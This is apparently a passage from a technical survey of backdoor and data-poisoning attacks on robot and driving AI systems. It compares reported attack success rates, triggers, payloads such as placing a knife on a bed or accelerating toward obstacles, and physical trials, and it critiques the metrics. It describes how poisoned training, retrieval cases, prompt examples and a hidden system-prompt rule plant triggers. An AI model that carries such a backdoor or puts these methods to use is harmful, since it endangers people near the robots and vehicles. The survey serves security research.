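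The table compares the rules. Studies often report percentages without run counts, so the counts are inferred from the percentages. For example, 98.6% fits 493 successes in 500 runs.

| Attack and source | What counts as success | Baseline in the rule | Likely runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA with red mug, *BadVLA* | Lost task success, scaled by performance without the trigger | Clean model with and without the trigger | 60 per suite | 97.8% on OpenVLA |
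| DropVLA with both triggers, Li and colleagues | Arm stays still throughout | None | 100 per suite | 95.0% on OpenVLA |
| DropVLA set to open early, *TrapVLA* | Gripper first opens near a chosen point | None | 500 per suite, 350 for Goal | 7.3% on OpenVLA-OFT |
| SilentDrift, *SilentDrift* | Relative loss of task success | Poisoned model without the trigger | 500 per suite | 93.2% on VLA-Adapter |
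| GoBA, *TMT* | No attack rule, only original task success | Poisoned model without the trigger | 500 on LIBERO-10 | Task success falls from 95.0% to 0.4% |
| BackdoorVLA, Li and colleagues | Arm reproduces the attacker's sequence | None | 90 on most suites | 75.4% on OpenVLA |
| TrapVLA, *TrapVLA* | Gripper first opens or closes near a chosen point | None | 500 per suite, 350 for Goal | 96.0% on OpenVLA-OFT |

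DropVLA's 7.3% means that the gripper rarely opened first at the place *TrapVLA* required, a precision that DropVLA wasn't designed to achieve. It doesn't mean that the gripper usually stayed shut. That requirement may not explain the whole difference between the two DropVLA rows, because the two tests also used different models and training data.

BackdoorVLA's payload is much harder to achieve than BadVLA's, so its lower score of 75.4% also doesn't show that it is a weaker attack. BadVLA, despite its higher score, would not help an attacker who wanted a particular object moved.

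### What AttackVLA standardised

Li and colleagues tried to compare the attacks under similar conditions. They tested six attacks on unpoisoned models and three backdoor attacks, using the four LIBERO suites and up to three models: OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast. Most of the earlier attacks had been tested only on OpenVLA. For the backdoors, they fixed the poisoning rate at 4%. The shared setup removes several reasons why results might differ between attacks.

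Backdoors worked more consistently across the three models than attacks on unpoisoned models did. The BadVLA backdoor almost always made the task fail on each model, but UADA, which uses a specially designed image patch on an unpoisoned model, caused failure in 100% of runs on OpenVLA and 39% on SpatialVLA. Backdoors are probably more consistent because an attacker trains one into each model separately, whereas a patch has to exploit weaknesses the model already has.

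AttackVLA uses one success rule for attacks that disrupt the task, another for attacks that freeze the arm and a third for BackdoorVLA. Li and colleagues score DropVLA by the second rule, which is a strange fit because an arm can open its gripper and keep moving. DropVLA scores lower on LIBERO-Goal, and they explain that some tasks there don't involve letting go of an object. That wouldn't obviously lower the score under a rule that measured whether the arm stopped moving.

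The rule for disruption counts every failed run as a successful attack, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may come from the model's own limitations. UADA's success rate on SpatialVLA was between 16% and 34% on three suites but 82.8% on LIBERO-10. The versions of SpatialVLA that they had poisoned for BackdoorVLA failed 77% to 86% of LIBERO-10 runs without a trigger. If the unpoisoned model failed about as often, the patch may have had almost no effect, and the 82.8% would mostly reflect how hard the tasks are.

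Two tables in the BackdoorVLA study give different averages for π0-fast, 48.2% and 43.2%, apparently for the same 4% setting. The study's overall average of 58.4% uses the higher figure. Using the lower one would reduce it to about 57%.

### Missing controls and missing harm

Among these six attacks, BadVLA has the clearest control for the trigger's own effect, because its main results include a clean model tested with the trigger in view. The mug and the stick lowered the clean model's success by at most 3.4 percentage points on any suite, and the pixel block didn't lower it at all. The main results for SilentDrift, BackdoorVLA and TrapVLA don't include this test. The omission probably matters little when the trigger is a small dot and triggered success falls from 95% to 6%. It matters more for TrapVLA, because an unfamiliar opening phrase might also make a clean model grasp less accurately.

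Tests with near-triggers are rarer, and researchers tend to present the results as a strength of the attack. In *TrapVLA*, replacing one word of each trigger phrase with a synonym, such as "viewpoint" for "perspective", left average attack success between 89% and 95%. *TrapVLA* describes this as robustness, but for the robot's owner it is also a high false activation rate, because the backdoor responds to phrases that the attacker never chose. The study doesn't test unrelated polite openings, so it can't show whether the model responds to the meaning of a phrase or to almost any words placed before the instruction.

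SilentDrift's attack success rate was 95.6% with a red dot, 95.2% with a blue one and 96.0% with a green one. If the researchers trained a separate model for each colour, this shows only that each colour can serve as a trigger. If they tested all three on a model trained with red, that model would be reacting to coloured dots in general, and an ordinary sticker might set it off. For BackdoorVLA, Li and colleagues trained separate models with the object alone and with the word alone, which similarly doesn't show how a model trained with both would respond to only one.

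None of the results above include contact force, damage or danger to people. The physics software underneath LIBERO calculates contacts to move the objects, so a researcher could easily record the hardest contact in each run, the hand's highest speed and the height from which an object falls. These measurements would distinguish between runs that count as the same failed task. For example, a mug released 2 cm above a table lands at about 0.6 m/s, while one released from 40 cm lands at 2.8 m/s with 20 times the energy.

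Measuring the danger to people would require new simulated scenes. A researcher could place a simulated hand beside the plate and record how often the arm touches it, how fast, and with what object. The same test should be run on a clean model with the trigger present, since a robot without a backdoor may also hit the hand when it misses its target. Until someone runs such tests, researchers can't tell from an attack success rate (ASR) of 98% on LIBERO whether the triggered robot would spill soup or injure a person.

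## Experiments with language-model planners in simulated homes

In some household robots, a language model turns a request such as "put the dish in the sink" into a plan, and ready-made skills for walking, finding objects and grasping them carry out each step. A backdoor in the language model changes the plan but not the skills, so the robot can carry out a harmful plan as competently as a normal one.

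### From a request to a program

Two of the studies below attack planners based on *ProgPrompt* (2022). The language model receives a list of the actions the robot can take, a list of objects in the home, at least one worked example, and the new task as the name of an unfinished function. It then writes the rest of the function. To put a wine glass away, for example, the function sends the robot to the kitchen, finds and grabs the glass, opens the cabinet, puts the glass inside and closes the door.

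This design makes a long payload easier to achieve. In the LIBERO experiments, a poisoned model had to produce every movement of the attacker's task, whereas a poisoned planner only has to name the right skills in the right order. But the attacker can use only the skills the robot already has, unless the attack also adds new ones.

### How a simulator checks a goal

*VirtualHome* (2018) describes a simulator in which a character in a game engine carries out household programs. Researchers define each task by conditions that should be true at the end. *Tree-Planner* (2023) gives the examples On(TV) for turning on the television and On(character, chair) for sitting down. If a task has $n$ conditions $g_i$, the two usual scores are

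$$\text{success}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[g_i\text{ is true}]\qquad\quad \text{goal-condition recall}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[g_i\text{ is true}]$$

A robot that meets three of four conditions has a recall of 75% and a success of zero.

OmniGibson is a newer simulator with more detailed physics. According to *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), it can simulate fluids and flexible materials, and its developers used it to build 1,000 household activities. The goals are again symbolic. Software translates the simulated state into statements such as "the knife is on the sofa", in a language that *BEHAVIOR* (2021) introduced. *VisualAgentBench* (2024) turned OmniGibson into a test for vision-language models, which choose actions such as "grasp" and "put inside".

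### BALD: a word, a scene or a retrieved example

*Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (2024) presents three attacks, together called BALD. In each, the attacker fine-tunes a language model and publishes it for others to download. The first attack's trigger is a rare phrase that someone has to insert into the robot's instructions while the robot is running. The second attack's trigger is a scene, such as a grey trash bin in the road, and the attacker needs no access to the running system.

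The third attack targets planners that look up similar past cases in a database before deciding. The attacker adds a case that is true and looks harmless but contains the trigger phrase. When the robot encounters a similar scene, the search tool copies that case into the prompt, and the phrase activates the backdoor.

The researchers tested BALD on GPT-3.5, LLaMA2 and PaLM2, all long out of date. In the driving tests, the models read a written description of the traffic and chose an action. One payload was to choose the lane with the shorter time to collision, and the other was to accelerate towards the trash bin. The trigger phrase worked in 100% of cases on all three models. Scenes were less reliable:

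| Model | Highway: trigger scene | Highway: similar scene | City: trigger scene | City: similar scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95.1% | 13.1% | 78.0% | 12.0% |
| LLaMA2 | 74.2% | 22.6% | 86.0% | 16.0% |
| PaLM2 | 100.0% | 42.0% | 36.0% | 2.0% |

The "similar scene" columns show how often near-triggers, such as a bin of another colour or a grey mailbox, falsely activated the backdoor. The researchers put the success rate of scene triggers above 65%. Each model's average over the two tests is above that figure, but PaLM2's rate in the city test was 36%.

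Adding near-triggers to the training data and teaching the model to reason differently about them reduced false activation. Without these steps, GPT-3.5 accelerated in 94% of the city trigger scenes and 96% of the similar scenes, so it had not learned to tell them apart.

The retrieval attack succeeded 95% to 100% of the time on the highway, where the researchers chose a specific scene, a red Mazda with its hazard lights on. In the city, it succeeded 35.5% of the time on all three models. The identical figures make sense because the models shared a search tool, which found a poisoned case in only that share of the scenes, and the payload followed whenever it did. The city database held only 3 poisoned cases and 25 ordinary ones. In a database of thousands, the poisoned cases would compete with many more ordinary ones.

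In these tests, the model responded to scene descriptions that GPT-4 had written from images, and no car moved. GPT-4 was instructed to mention a grey bin even if it couldn't detect one. The results therefore measure how the model responds to a sentence about a bin. A real car's perception software might miss the bin or label it a grey box.

### The knife on the bed

In VirtualHome, the BALD attack tries to make the planner put a knife on a bed. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the knife ended up on the bed, "without considering other states". The attack succeeded 100% of the time with the trigger phrase, 100% with retrieved text and 85% with a scene.

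A run can therefore count as a successful attack even if the robot also does what its user asked. In one of the study's examples, the program puts the plate in the sink as requested, then finds a knife and carries it to the bed. The user might think the robot is working properly until they find the knife. An attack that made the robot abandon the dishes, knock over a lamp and leave the knife on the bed would get the same score.

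The three household results also come from different tests. The phrase and retrieval attacks used ten standard tasks, of which a clean fine-tuned model completed 40%. The scene trigger was any task in a kitchen, and six of the ten standard tasks involved a kitchen, so the researchers needed other tasks to measure ordinary performance. They had GPT-4 write programs for 19 tasks outside the kitchen and treated the state each program produced as the correct answer. The poisoned model's 67% success rate on these tasks therefore measures how often its results matched GPT-4's, which may have contained mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that the figures aren't directly comparable.

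A kitchen is also a poor trigger for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because a household robot would probably enter one on its first day and its owner would soon become suspicious of what it does with knives.

### A program that waits for a phone

*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, also from 2024, tests an attack that poisons worked examples in the planner's prompt. For up to 20 rounds, one language model rewrites the examples and another evaluates the resulting programs. By default, the attack poisons four of the eight examples.

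In VirtualHome, the text triggers were the words "put", "give" and "set". When one appeared in the request, the attack was meant to make GPT-3.5 write a program containing a faulty function. The program ran normally unless the robot saw a blue mobile phone, which it threw away. According to *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, this happened in 82.5% of triggered cases.

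The false activation rate of 7.5% is how often the model wrote a faulty program when the request contained no trigger word. Such a program would do no harm if no blue phone was in view. The rate also leaves out accidental use of the real triggers, which could be common because people often ask household robots to put things somewhere, and many homes have a phone on the coffee table.

Even with clean examples, the planner completed only 18% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 16% with poisoned ones. The attacker's task succeeded far more often because it was always the same and its steps were already written in the faulty function.

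The poisoned examples only make the language model call that function. The attacker must also install it in the robot's software, perhaps through an update. Someone who can do that could hide the same check for a blue phone in any function the robot uses regularly, without poisoning a prompt. The language model makes the attack more selective, but much of the danger comes from ordinary malicious code.

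### The vehicle trial

The same researchers moved the attack to small robot cars and then to a commercial self-driving vehicle in beta testing. The visual trigger was a picture of a dog in a helmet. The small cars drove at about 1 km/h and completed 20 runs with the picture and 20 without it in each of three situations:

| Task | Failures without the picture | Failures with the picture |
|---|---|---|
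| Staying in lane | 20% | 100% |
| Avoiding the car ahead | 25% | 90% |
| Parking | 25% | 95% |

The picture added between 65 and 80 percentage points. Without it, the cars were already failing in at least a fifth of runs.

The instruction to the full-size vehicle was "Go straight slowly and stop behind the box", and the word "slowly" made the language model write the faulty program. The vehicle hit cardboard boxes in 8 of 10 trials with the picture of the dog beside the road and in none without it, though ten trials give only a rough estimate of either rate. The camera system recognised the dog in 8 of the 10 triggered trials and missed it in the other two because of distance and viewing angle, so the camera system, not the program, limited the attack.

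In three of the eight collisions, the vehicle began to warn and brake during the last half second. The researchers point out that this is too late for a human driver to react. How much the braking helped depends on speed, since a car covers 2.8 m in half a second at 20 km/h but only 0.7 m at 5 km/h.

In the trial, unlike in the tests in simulated homes, a real camera captured a trigger on paper, and a real vehicle hit something as a result. But the attacker also supplied part of the vehicle's code, so the result provides little evidence about backdoors hidden in a model's weights.

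### A rule in the robot's instructions

*Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026) considers a more recent attack that also needs no poisoned examples. In it, a company that sells access to a robot controller secretly adds a rule to the language model's standing instructions, telling the robot to stop if it has just made three particular movements in order. The owner would see the same behavior as with a backdoor, although this is not strictly one because the model doesn't learn the rule in training.

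In one set of tests, simulated four-legged robots had four minutes to leave a room. An attack counted as successful if the robot was still in the room at the end, though some ordinary runs also ended that way. The attack succeeded in all 10 runs in every setting except one, where it succeeded in 9. In the failed run, the robot happened to start near the door and left before the attack began.

Obidov and colleagues inserted the three movements into the robot's memory themselves instead of waiting for the robot to make them. The experiment shows, unsurprisingly, that a language model will follow a simple written rule. It doesn't show how often the trigger would occur, and the backdoor would be useless if the robot never made the three movements in sequence.

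### BEAT: an object seen from any angle

In *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in vision-language planners, using objects such as a knife as triggers. Unlike a written phrase, an object looks different from each side of the room, so the planner has to recognise it from many angles. These planners choose one action at a time and receive a new image after each, so the robot can begin its user's task and switch to the attacker's when the trigger comes into view.

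In OmniGibson, a kitchen knife triggered the backdoor, and the payload was to pick up the knife and place it on the sofa. In EB-ALFRED, a second set of household tasks, the payload was to pick up a vase and drop it on the floor. Successful attacks took nine steps on average. As with BALD, the attacker trains the model and publishes it.

The first of two training stages mixes demonstrations of ordinary tasks with demonstrations of the payload. For one model in OmniGibson, the attacker's data made up a third of the total.

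The second stage uses pairs of images from the same moment in the same scene, one with the knife and one without it. The history of actions is identical, so only the image can tell the model what to do. Write $r(a)$ for how much more likely the new model $\pi_\theta$ is to choose an action $a$ than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from the first stage, on a logarithmic scale:

$$r(a)=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h,v)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h,v)$$

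Here $h$ is the history and $v$ is the image. Training then minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(a^w)-r(a^l)\,]\big)-\frac{\alpha}{|a^w|}\log\pi_\theta(a^w\mid h,v)$$

where $a^w$ is the action the attacker wants for that image, $a^l$ is the one to avoid, $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $|a^w|$ is the length of the written action. The first term shrinks as the new model favours the wanted action over the other one more than the frozen copy did. The second keeps that action likely overall. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of each. With the knife in view, the wanted action is the payload, and without it, the ordinary action.

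The table shows how this second stage affected two models. The last two columns give the share of the user's tasks that the poisoned model completed when no trigger was present.

| Model and test | ASR, first stage only | ASR, both stages | False activation, first stage only | False activation, both stages | User's tasks, first stage only | User's tasks, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
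| Qwen2-VL, OmniGibson | 47.6% | 77.9% | 7.0% | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| Qwen2-VL, EB-ALFRED | 40.2% | 59.2% | 22.5% | 0% | 17% | 34% |
| InternVL3, OmniGibson | 46.5% | 74.1% | 50.0% | 0% | 11% | 23% |
| InternVL3, EB-ALFRED | 69.0% | 80.8% | 81.3% | 0% | 16% | 26% |

The paired images improved every result. After the first stage alone, InternVL3 behaved as if it had seen a vase in 81.3% of vase-free EB-ALFRED runs, which an owner would almost certainly notice. After both stages, this never happened. The poisoned models also completed 1 to 4 percentage points more ordinary tasks than clean models with similar training, a difference small enough that it may be due to chance.

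Zhan and colleagues also attacked GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which didn't allow the second stage with images. Their first attempts failed. After extra training on the moments when the trigger appears, the attack success rate was 32.4% in OmniGibson and 55.8% in EB-ALFRED.

The 0% false activation rates don't show whether objects that resemble the trigger would activate the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues counted a false activation when the model wrote that it had seen the trigger in a scene without it, but they didn't choose scenes to include lookalikes. A butter knife or a metal ruler might still activate the backdoor.

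The study describes 100 triggered test scenes for each benchmark, but an attack success rate of 77.9% is impossible with 100 runs. The researchers may have left out runs in which the robot never saw the knife, which is the trigger. If so, the rate covers only robots that saw it, and the attack would succeed on a smaller share of all robots in homes with a knife.

The OmniGibson test made the knife easier to notice by drawing labelled boxes around relevant objects in the robot's view. EB-ALFRED had no boxes, and most attacks that failed there did so because the robot didn't react to a small or partly hidden vase. The claim that the backdoor still works as the viewpoint changes therefore rests mainly on EB-ALFRED, where the success rates were 59.2% and 80.8%.

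Zhan and colleagues also put knives in odd places, such as bathrooms, gardens and supermarkets, and the backdoor activated 92.3% of the time. Activation means only that the robot started the attacker's plan, not that it finished. In another test, a model that went through only the second stage of training activated almost exactly when it should, scoring at least 0.985 on a measure where 1 means no missed or false activations. But it finished the attacker's plan only 58.1% to 67.6% of the time, because it had never learned to do household tasks well.

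### What a symbolic goal measures

Checking the final state, unlike checking the robot's commands, shows whether an action succeeded. In tests of current models, *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports five episodes in which GPT-6 Astra came within 20 cm of its target and gave the command to sit, but never managed to sit down. If an attacker had wanted the robot to sit on someone's laptop, counting commands would have recorded five successful attacks, even though the laptop was unharmed.

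But a symbolic state leaves out most of what determines whether someone gets hurt. "The knife is on the bed" is true of both a blunt table knife lying flat and a carving knife under a blanket. BALD's object is named "cutleryknife" in VirtualHome, which suggests a table knife. The condition can also be met even if nobody uses the bed.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone lies down without noticing the knife in one case in 50, and that one in ten of those people is cut. A thousand completed plans would then cause two injuries. If the robot left the knife on a cot instead, the number of injuries might be far higher, even though the attack success rate would be the same. Neither BALD nor BEAT provides the figures needed for this calculation.

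A final-state check can also miss danger along the way. A robot might carry the knife past a child before placing it on the sofa, and the check would record only that the attack succeeded. Failed attacks can be dangerous too, as in the LIBERO tests. In BEAT's OmniGibson tests, the robot sometimes started the attacker's plan correctly but failed to navigate or grasp. Those failures lower the attack success rate, but a robot that gets stuck while carrying a knife may be no safer than one that completes the plan.

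Researchers who study accidental harm already have better checks. *IS-Bench* (2025), which also uses OmniGibson, reports one success rate that ignores safety violations and another that counts a run only if the robot completed the task and met every safety condition. The simulator tests some of these conditions before each action and others only at the end, according to *EMBGuard* (2026). *SafeRelBench* (2026) also gives separate scores for the task, safety during the task and safety at the end.

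A backdoor study could use the same method, for example to record whether the robot ever carried a blade within a metre of a person. It could also follow *PAIR* (2026), which tests planners with perfect physical execution separately from robots that have to perform the movements themselves. Researchers could then tell whether a low attack success rate meant that the planner had rejected the harmful plan or that the robot had failed to carry it out.

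## Trials with real vehicles and robots

Researchers describe several kinds of backdoor test as physical. In the simplest, they photograph a real object and give the picture to a poisoned model, as Gu and colleagues did with a Post-it note on a stop sign. This shows that the model can recognise the trigger through a real lens, but the test involves no movement. A small-scale car adds motors, delays and a view that changes as it drives, usually at about 1 km/h on an indoor track. A full-size vehicle on a closed site adds weight and stopping distance. On a robot arm, the poisoned policy has to control a series of movements, each of which changes the next camera image.

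A physical trial of a backdoor attack runs the poisoned policy on a real vehicle or robot. Syeda and Elmahallawy showed the behaviour they intended on a low-cost arm, the DOFBOT Pro, but they scripted its movements and left testing the poisoned policy for later. Guo and colleagues used 100 real recordings for each of five tasks, such as opening a drawer, but these were training demonstrations and don't show what a poisoned policy would do.

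### Traffic cones beside the lane

Two older studies attacked lane detection, in which a network marks the lane boundaries in a camera image and other software steers between them. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used two traffic cones as the trigger, one upright and one lying beside it, just outside the lane. Cones are common on roads, but the researchers didn't find this arrangement in the driving datasets they checked. The trigger made the network mark a false lane boundary, which led the car out of its lane.

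The attacker in this study supplies or annotates training images without knowing which lane-detection method the victim will use. One version of the attack uses false annotations. In the other, the poisoned image looks normal and has a correct annotation, but its content changes when the training software shrinks it, so someone who inspects only the full-size image would miss the problem.

Most of the results come from recorded images. Han and colleagues measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the direction that the detected lane implied. They tested four models, each on 50 images with the cones and 50 without. For one of them, PolyLaneNet, the average angles were:

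- Clean model, no cones: 2.7°
- Clean model, cones: 3.1°
- Poisoned model, no cones: 2.7°
- Poisoned model, cones: 24.0°

The backdoor therefore added about 21°. Only 20 false annotations among 3,626 training images were enough to produce an average error of 23.4°. However, the researchers seem to have measured the angle in the camera image, where perspective distorts directions, so an error of 24° doesn't mean that the car would turn by 24°.

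The researchers then tested the attack outdoors with a Weston unmanned ground vehicle and an Apollo vehicle from the Chinese company Baidu, in a car park and on what they call a normal road area. The ground vehicle steered left at a right turn and hit trees at the roadside. This is stronger evidence than the angles because a real vehicle acted on a poisoned model's output. But the main paper doesn't report how many runs there were or how often the vehicle stayed in its lane, so the crash shows only that the attack can work.

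### Marks that look like mud

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* that a trigger with a fixed shape and position would often fail on a moving car. Their attack, BadLANE, uses irregular brown marks that resemble mud on the road or the camera lens. During training, the marks vary in shape and position, and some appear under simulated sun, shadow, rain or snow.

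The researchers compared BadLANE with their own version of the cone attack, using edited images and a poisoning rate of 10%. The payload shifted the detected lanes sideways by 60 pixels in an image 1,280 pixels wide. The attack success rate (ASR) was the share of lane points that the model placed within 20 pixels of the attacker's false position. These are the results for the LaneATT model:

| Condition in the edited images | Cones | Mud-like marks |
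|---|---|---|
| No change | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Trigger in a different position | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Different viewpoint | 64.1% | 94.4% |
| Sunlight | 51.4% | 92.0% |
| Shadow | 52.4% | 94.1% |
| Rain | 78.6% | 93.8% |

The lowest figures probably mean that the cones had no effect. On PolyLaneNet, a plain white square scored between 52.6% and 52.9% in every condition, including the one it was trained for. The model had apparently never learned to respond to the square, yet about half of its lane points still counted as successes. An attack success rate of 92% is therefore less impressive than it looks, because an attack with no effect seems to score around 50%.

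Zhang and colleagues also ran the poisoned LaneATT model on a JetBot, a small robot car, at 1 km/h on a straight indoor track. They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane. Each cell in the table covers 20 runs.

| Camera and light | Clean road and lens | Mud stickers on the road | Dirty lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level camera, indoor daylight | 1 | 19 | 17 |
| Camera tilted 30° down, indoor daylight | 1 | 18 | 17 |
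| Level camera, bright light | 2 | 18 | 15 |

The marks clearly changed what the car did, and their effect varied little with view and light. But the bright setting was only about 1,000 lux, roughly a hundredth of direct sunlight. The researchers also didn't test an unpoisoned model with the stickers or the dirty lens. Dirt on a camera could confuse an ordinary lane detector, so the backdoor may not have caused all of the departures.

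BadLANE also responded to mud patterns that weren't in its training data. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage for the attacker, but it also means that the car's owner could trigger the backdoor by driving on any muddy road.

### Balloons in photographs

In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) attacked models that take an image of a road scene and recommend an action in words. For their attack, BadVLMDriver, they assumed that a malicious supplier provides the finished model. The trigger is a traffic cone, football, balloon, rose or fire hydrant, and the payload is advice to brake or accelerate suddenly.

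Ni and colleagues first tested the attack on nuScenes images with the trigger object added by image-editing software. The attack's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 ranged from 57.8% with a fire hydrant as the trigger to 89.5% with a balloon. In both cases, the attacker wanted the model to advise accelerating. On unedited images, the model gave the attacker's advice at most 3.7% of the time.

The researchers then used real photographs: 25 with a cone, 25 with a football and 100 with people holding a red balloon. They took some themselves and found others online. The poisoned LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration for 92% of the balloon photographs.

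No vehicle acted on this advice. In the systems that the researchers describe, a conventional planner turns the model's recommendation into control signals, and it might not accelerate towards a person detected by another sensor. The study reports only that the distances in the photographs varied. A car travelling at 50 km/h takes more than four seconds to cover 60 m but 0.7 seconds to cover 10 m, so the distance at which the model first responds to the balloon could determine whether anything else has time to intervene.

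Ni and colleagues also had no matching set of photographs without the trigger, such as people holding nothing or holding a balloon of another colour. They measured false activation on nuScenes images instead. In another experiment, they trained only on poisoned images, without the paired ordinary ones. Attack success rose to between 98% and 100%, but the model also gave the attacker's advice on 96% to 100% of images with no trigger. The success rate alone would have made this look like a better attack.

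### A whole task from 1% poisoned data

Huang and colleagues tested their two-stage attack in simulation and on a real robot arm. The attack makes the robot ignore its instruction and carry out a complete task instead, picking up the trigger object and putting it in a place the attacker chose.

In the first, the attacker tunes the trigger object against the unchanged model. The second adds two small sets of weights, trains one on clean demonstrations and the other on poisoned ones, and later merges both into the model. In ordinary mixed training, the two kinds of demonstration pushed the weights in conflicting directions 68% of the time. Training them separately reduced this to 38%.

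Each update $d$ to the weights that learn the backdoor also has to meet two conditions:

$$\min_d\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d-d_0\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle h_c,d\rangle\ge 0,\quad \langle g_t,d\rangle\ge\beta\lVert g_t\rVert^2$$

Here $h_c$ and $g_t$ are the gradients of the error on clean and poisoned demonstrations, and $d_0$ is their average. The first condition stops a small update from making clean performance worse. The second requires some progress on the payload, and $\beta$ sets how much. Training uses the update closest to $d_0$ that satisfies both conditions.

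In the simulated tests on LIBERO-Spatial, an attack counted as a success only if the arm approached the trigger object, grasped it, lifted it and released it on the plate, within 5.2 cm of the centre. The object then had to stay almost still for 12 consecutive steps. The poisoned OpenVLA-OFT model met these criteria in 86.4% of 500 triggered runs, and it completed 95.2% of its ordinary tasks without the trigger.

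The average across four models and four suites was 78.2%. The better of two earlier attacks, retrained with the same 1% of poisoned data, averaged 15.5%. The earlier attacks nearly always moved the arm towards the trigger object but often failed to finish the task. With GoBA on OpenVLA-OFT, the share of runs that released the object was about 50 percentage points lower than the share that lifted it.

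The tuned trigger contributed more than the new training method. Success on LIBERO-Spatial was 68.8% with the tuned trigger and ordinary training, compared with 20.4% with an untuned trigger and the full training method. An attacker who can contribute 1% of the data but can't examine the model should therefore expect a success rate much lower than 86.4%.

### The same attack on a real arm

For the physical trials, Huang and colleagues used a six-joint AgileX PiPER arm and the π0.5 model. They trained one policy for four tasks and again poisoned about 1% of the demonstrations. The trigger was a blue cup, and the attacker's task was always to put it on a white plate. Each figure below is out of 20 trials, except in the last row.

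| Instructed task | Clean policy, no cup: task completed | Poisoned policy, no cup: task completed | Poisoned policy, cup: attacker's task completed | Poisoned policy, cup: instructed task failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto plate | 15 | 14 | 12 | 16 |
| Toy apple into bowl | 14 | 14 | 8 | 20 |
| Yellow cup into tray | 14 | 14 | 12 | 18 |
| Apple, bowl and tray, in two steps | 7 | 6 | 14 | 18 |
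| Total out of 80 | 50 | 48 | 46 | 72 |

The arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 triggered trials, or 57.5%. The difference from 86.4% does not measure the simulator's error, because the models and tasks were different. A closer comparison is π0.5's average of 80.3% on the attacker's task in simulation. But the physical setup was also harder in general. The poisoned π0.5 completed 93.2% of its ordinary tasks in simulation and 60% on the real arm.

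The poisoned policy failed the instructed task in 72 of 80 trials with the trigger cup in view and in 32 of 80 without it. The cup raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points (95% interval roughly 37 to 63). Huang and colleagues did not run the clean policy with the cup in view, so some of this increase may come from an extra object getting in the way rather than from the backdoor.

The arm completed the attacker's task in 46 trials. In another 26, it completed neither its assigned task nor the attacker's, which counts only as disruption. The 46 completed attacks are more convincing evidence of a backdoor, because an arm told to move an apple might fail for many reasons, but it is very unlikely to place a cup on a plate by accident in more than half of its trials.

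The attack succeeded most often on the last task, even though the arm performed that task worst. This is probably because the instructed task took two steps, while the attacker's took only one. A backdoored robot may perform a simple harmful action more reliably than its intended, more complicated job.

The poisoned policy completed the yellow-cup task as often as the clean one did, which is weak evidence that a near-trigger, in this case a cup of another colour, doesn't activate the backdoor. However, the researchers didn't test unfamiliar surroundings or new arrangements of objects. They also describe the physical trigger only as a blue cup, so it is unclear whether they tuned its appearance, which made a large difference in simulation.

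### What ten trials can show

Physical trials are slow and expensive, so researchers usually run few of them. In the full-size vehicle trial in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, the vehicle hit cardboard boxes in 8 of 10 runs with the trigger. The observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could be quite different. An exact 95% interval runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

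$$\sum_{k=8}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{10-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{10}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{10-k}=0.025$$

The interval for the collision rate is about 44% to 97%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, 8 or more collisions would happen only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper limit, 8 or fewer would be equally rare. If the vehicle had crashed in 80 of 100 runs, the interval would be 71% to 87%. For the robot arm's 46 successes in 80 trials, the interval is about 46% to 68%.

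The vehicle had no collisions in 10 runs without the trigger, but its true collision rate without the trigger could still be as high as 31%. Even so, if the trigger made no difference, a split as uneven as 8 collisions with it and none without it would occur less than once in 1,000 experiments. Ten trials can therefore be enough to show that a trigger works, but not to estimate how often it does.

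These intervals also cover only the chance variation between similar runs. Each time, the vehicle drove at the same test site in daylight, towards the same kind of cardboard box. A thousand more runs there would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show what happens at night or on a different road.

### The trials side by side

The table lists the trials in which a machine moved under the control of a poisoned system. It leaves out photographs, scripted demonstrations and the real-arm example of GoBA in *TMT*.

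| Study | Platform | Triggered trials | Controls | Outcome with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Unmanned ground vehicle and Apollo vehicle | Not stated | No counts given | Ground vehicle left its lane and hit trees |
| Zhang and colleagues | Small JetBot car | 120 | Poisoned model on a clean road, 60 runs | Left its lane in 104 runs, against 4 of 60 without |
| *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* | Small JetBot car | 60 | Same system without the picture, 60 runs | Failed in 57 runs, against 14 without |
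| *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* | Full-size vehicle on a closed site | 10 | Same system without the picture, 10 runs | Hit boxes in 8 runs, against 0 without |
| Burbano and colleagues (*BADControl*) | Two small robot cars | 3 runs of each attack | Clean controller with the trigger | Crashed in 50% to 100% of runs; clean controller never crashed |
| Rathbun and colleagues (Daze) | Turtlebot and Fetch robots | Examples only | One Turtlebot run without the trigger | Both crashed; the Fetch also dropped its ball |
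| Huang and colleagues | PiPER arm | 80 | Clean and poisoned policies without the cup, 80 runs each | Completed the attacker's task in 46 runs |
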